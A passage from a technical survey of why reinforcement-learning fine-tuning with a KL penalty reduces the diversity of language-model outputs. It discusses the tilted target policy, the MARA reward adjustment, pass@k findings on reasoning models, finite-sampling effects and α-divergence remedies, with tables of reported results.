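A policy can also lose variety by reaching its target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the odds between two responses under the tilt:

log [p(y)/p(y′)] = log [a(y)/a(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β

Suppose a base model is equally likely to write two poems, which a reward model scores at 0.80 and 0.81. With β at 0.001, the tilt makes the higher-scoring poem exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Even if the base model had been a thousand times less likely to write that poem than the other, the tilt would make it 22 times as likely. A score gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Few reward models can reliably distinguish poems to within 0.01, so a scoring error could determine which of the two the tuned model strongly favours.

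The formula also gives the β at which two responses become equally likely. For a simulation with two high-reward regions, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference would switch from the more familiar region to the higher-scoring one at a β of about 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

If two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as in the base model at every β, as they do in the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as another source of collapse, because a base model may overwhelmingly favour one right answer. In that case, training preserves an imbalance that the base model already had.

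Their first experiment shows a larger loss than this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, with a reward of 1 for either "1" or "2" in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The target keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers, but a run that settled on 2 would have reversed them, so the training procedure must have contributed to the loss.

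To give all good responses equal probability, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good response z that the base model finds most probable, and gives every response y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β log [a(z)/a(y)]

Substituting this into the tilt cancels a(y), so every good response gets the same probability. The adjustment can be tiny. If algebra and geometry each had a single wording, geometry would need a bonus of only 0.0022 to become as likely as algebra when β is 0.001.

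With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, using one reward model for training and another for the final test:

| Method | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
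| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(policy‖base) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(base‖policy) | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the test reward and the variety of wording, but every trained model's outputs varied less in meaning than the base model's. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the last row shows a clear gain. In two drug-design tasks, MARA increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4–12%, though broader measures of structural variety changed little.

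Giving all good responses equal probability is not always desirable. A checker that evaluates only the final answer accepts many solutions with odd or rambling wording, and MARA's ideal target gives each of them as much probability as an ordinary one. The base model's relative probabilities contain useful information about what people write, as well as the imbalances that GX-Chen and colleagues want to remove.

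### Full support does not mean variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same tilt. It proves that if the base model gives every response a positive probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. With β at 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the lower-scoring of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so nobody would ever see it. The guarantee also adds little for language models, because a standard network gives every token a positive probability with or without a KL penalty. Dymetman's collapsed bigram policy also had full support, even though 99.6% of the time it generated 000.

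### One attempt and many attempts

Most of the evidence from reasoning models concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning had higher pass@1 than their base models but lower pass@k when k was large. They found this with six training algorithms and took it as a sign that training sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones.

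Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared public reasoning models with their base models on 1,060 competition problems. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Trained model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | +14.9 | −0.8 (256 attempts) |
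| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | +39.6 | +1.0 (256 attempts) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Competition | +7.6 | −2.0 (128 attempts) |
| ProRL-1.5B | Competition | +11.4 | −2.1 (128 attempts) |
| AceReason-7B | Competition | +5.3 | +0.8 (128 attempts) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Competition | +3.7 | −0.1 (128 attempts) |

The losses are much smaller than the gains. Zhou's 0.8-point fall is about the size of the variation between training runs, and Yang found statistical support for a loss only in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Yang also re-examined nine public models under the shorter response limits common in earlier work. Only one narrowly met his criterion for an early gain followed by a later loss, and it no longer did after he corrected for multiple tests. Base models write longer solutions and run out of tokens more often, so the response limit alone can create or hide a loss.

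Yang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B himself with GRPO, using KL weights of 0.001 or 0.0001. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer of 3,000 new problems than the base model, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning had solved 24 more. Reducing the KL weight tenfold made little difference. GRPO reduced the number of distinct final answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, but most of the lost answers must have been wrong, since these problems generally have one right answer.

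### Why coverage can fall

The tilt raises the success rate on every problem the base model can solve, so it cannot explain a lower pass@k on the training problems. Zhou makes this point and attributes the drop to finite sampling. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 92% of the time. All eight attempts then get the same reward, so GRPO reinforces none of them. Training on easier problems also changes the shared parameters, which can make the rare solution even less likely.

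Zhou reports that pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. The size of this fall is uncertain, because Zhou counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups.

Zhou's remedy is to sample eight responses to each problem from the base model and, if none is right, to train on that problem with only a penalty on KL(policy‖base). Averaged over three runs, this raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH from 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. In single-run comparisons, leaving those problems out gave 26.7% and 70.5%, and a uniform KL penalty with a weight of 0.035 gave 23.8% and 70.3%. The uniform penalty preserved some coverage but slightly reduced single-attempt accuracy.

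Yang traces the losses to a small group of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 competition problems that their base model had solved at least once. Without those problems, neither model fell behind. Length limits did not cause the failures, since over 99% of the attempts ended normally with an answer. More than half of the attempts at a given problem gave the same wrong answer. On some of the most persistent failures, ProRL succeeded in only 17% of its attempts even when Yang started it with the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

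Success rates also diverged between problems that started out equally difficult. The base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. For a yes-or-no reward and a fixed β, the tilt keeps equal success rates equal and never lowers them. But these problems were not used in training, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Explaining the divergence also requires accounting for how training on other problems affected these two.

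*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the model as choosing among strategies that many problems share. As β approaches zero, training conditions the base model on the strategies that work best in training. Suppose the base model uses three strategies in 60%, 30% and 10% of its attempts, and training keeps only the two most common. If either of the two less common strategies solves a new problem, the base model solves it in 40% of attempts and the trained model in 33%. If only the rarest strategy solves it, the trained model never does. A minimum-KL update of strategies can therefore reduce coverage on new problems even if it reaches its target exactly.

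Under this account, coverage can rise or fall, and the paper reports both. After training on mathematics, Qwen's coverage of 30 competition problems rose from 23 to 25, while Gemma's fell from 20 to 18. Of 377 programming problems, Qwen solved 238 before training on mathematics and code together and 228 afterward. It solved 12 new problems but no longer solved 22 that it had solved before.

### Other divergences

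Reversing the arguments of the penalty changes the target. With a penalty on KL(base‖policy), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is

q(y) = βa(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now falls in inverse proportion to a reward gap, not exponentially. If two equally familiar responses have a reward gap of 0.1 and β is 0.001, the lower-scoring one keeps about 0.5% of the probability. That is enough to appear in a few hundred attempts, but the distribution is still highly concentrated. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves in general that one strategy can take almost all the probability under this penalty if the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

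In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend KL(base‖policy) and similar penalties over the usual KL(policy‖base). Measuring KL(base‖policy) requires samples from the base model, so the penalty rises when the policy abandons an old solution. They compare this to rehearsing earlier knowledge. The usual penalty is measured on samples from the policy, which stop including a solution once it becomes rare. Dymetman reports that Li and colleagues found the change improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

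Another approach keeps the filtered model as the target and changes how training measures the distance to it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use α-divergences, a family that runs from KL(filtered‖policy) at α = 0 to KL(policy‖filtered) at α = 1. Khalifa and colleagues' method for biographies corresponds to α = 0. For values in between, a right response earns

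[filtered(y)/policy(y)]^(1−α) − 1

and a wrong one earns −1. Suppose a policy is always right but uses geometry in only 1% of attempts, compared with 10% under the filtered model. With α at 0.25, geometry earns 4.6 and algebra −0.07, so training restores the rarer method. With α at 0.999, both earn almost exactly zero, and training has little reason to prefer either.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, the model did much better than its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with 16. On one problem it wrote the same proof 16 times. Setting α to 0.999 gave results similar to GRPO's. Setting it to 0.25 beat the base model at every number of attempts tested and gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods, but improved single-attempt accuracy less.

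Adding an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1 also let GRPO improve accuracy without losing much coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute diversity loss to minimising KL(policy‖target) within a limited family of policies, but most of their reinforcement-learning baselines had no KL penalty and therefore no unique target. Those runs show what happens when the objective scores all always-correct policies equally.

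### Target, family or optimizer

The explanations differ in what they blame, and their proposed remedies follow from this:

| Source | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Target | Raise the reward for rare good responses |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Target, through strategies that problems share | None considered here |
| Dymetman | Model family, with some collapse from the optimizer | Aim at the filtered model with another divergence |
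| Kruszewski and colleagues | Divergence used with a limited family | α-divergences |
| Zhou | Optimizer, through finite samples | Hold the policy near the base model on risky problems |

When rewards are graded and β is small, the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective is enough to explain a severe loss of diversity. With binary rewards, that policy loses no diversity among correct answers to the training prompts, so a loss there points to the limited set of policies the model can represent or to the optimizer. Finding a remedy does not always reveal the cause, because changing the divergence changes both the best policy the model can represent and the optimizer's path towards it.

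Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these effects by raising α gradually during training, which would encourage coverage early and accuracy late. They have not yet run this test. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained with a high α from the start, that would show that the training path affects coverage. If both models ended with the same coverage, the limits of the family would be the more likely cause.
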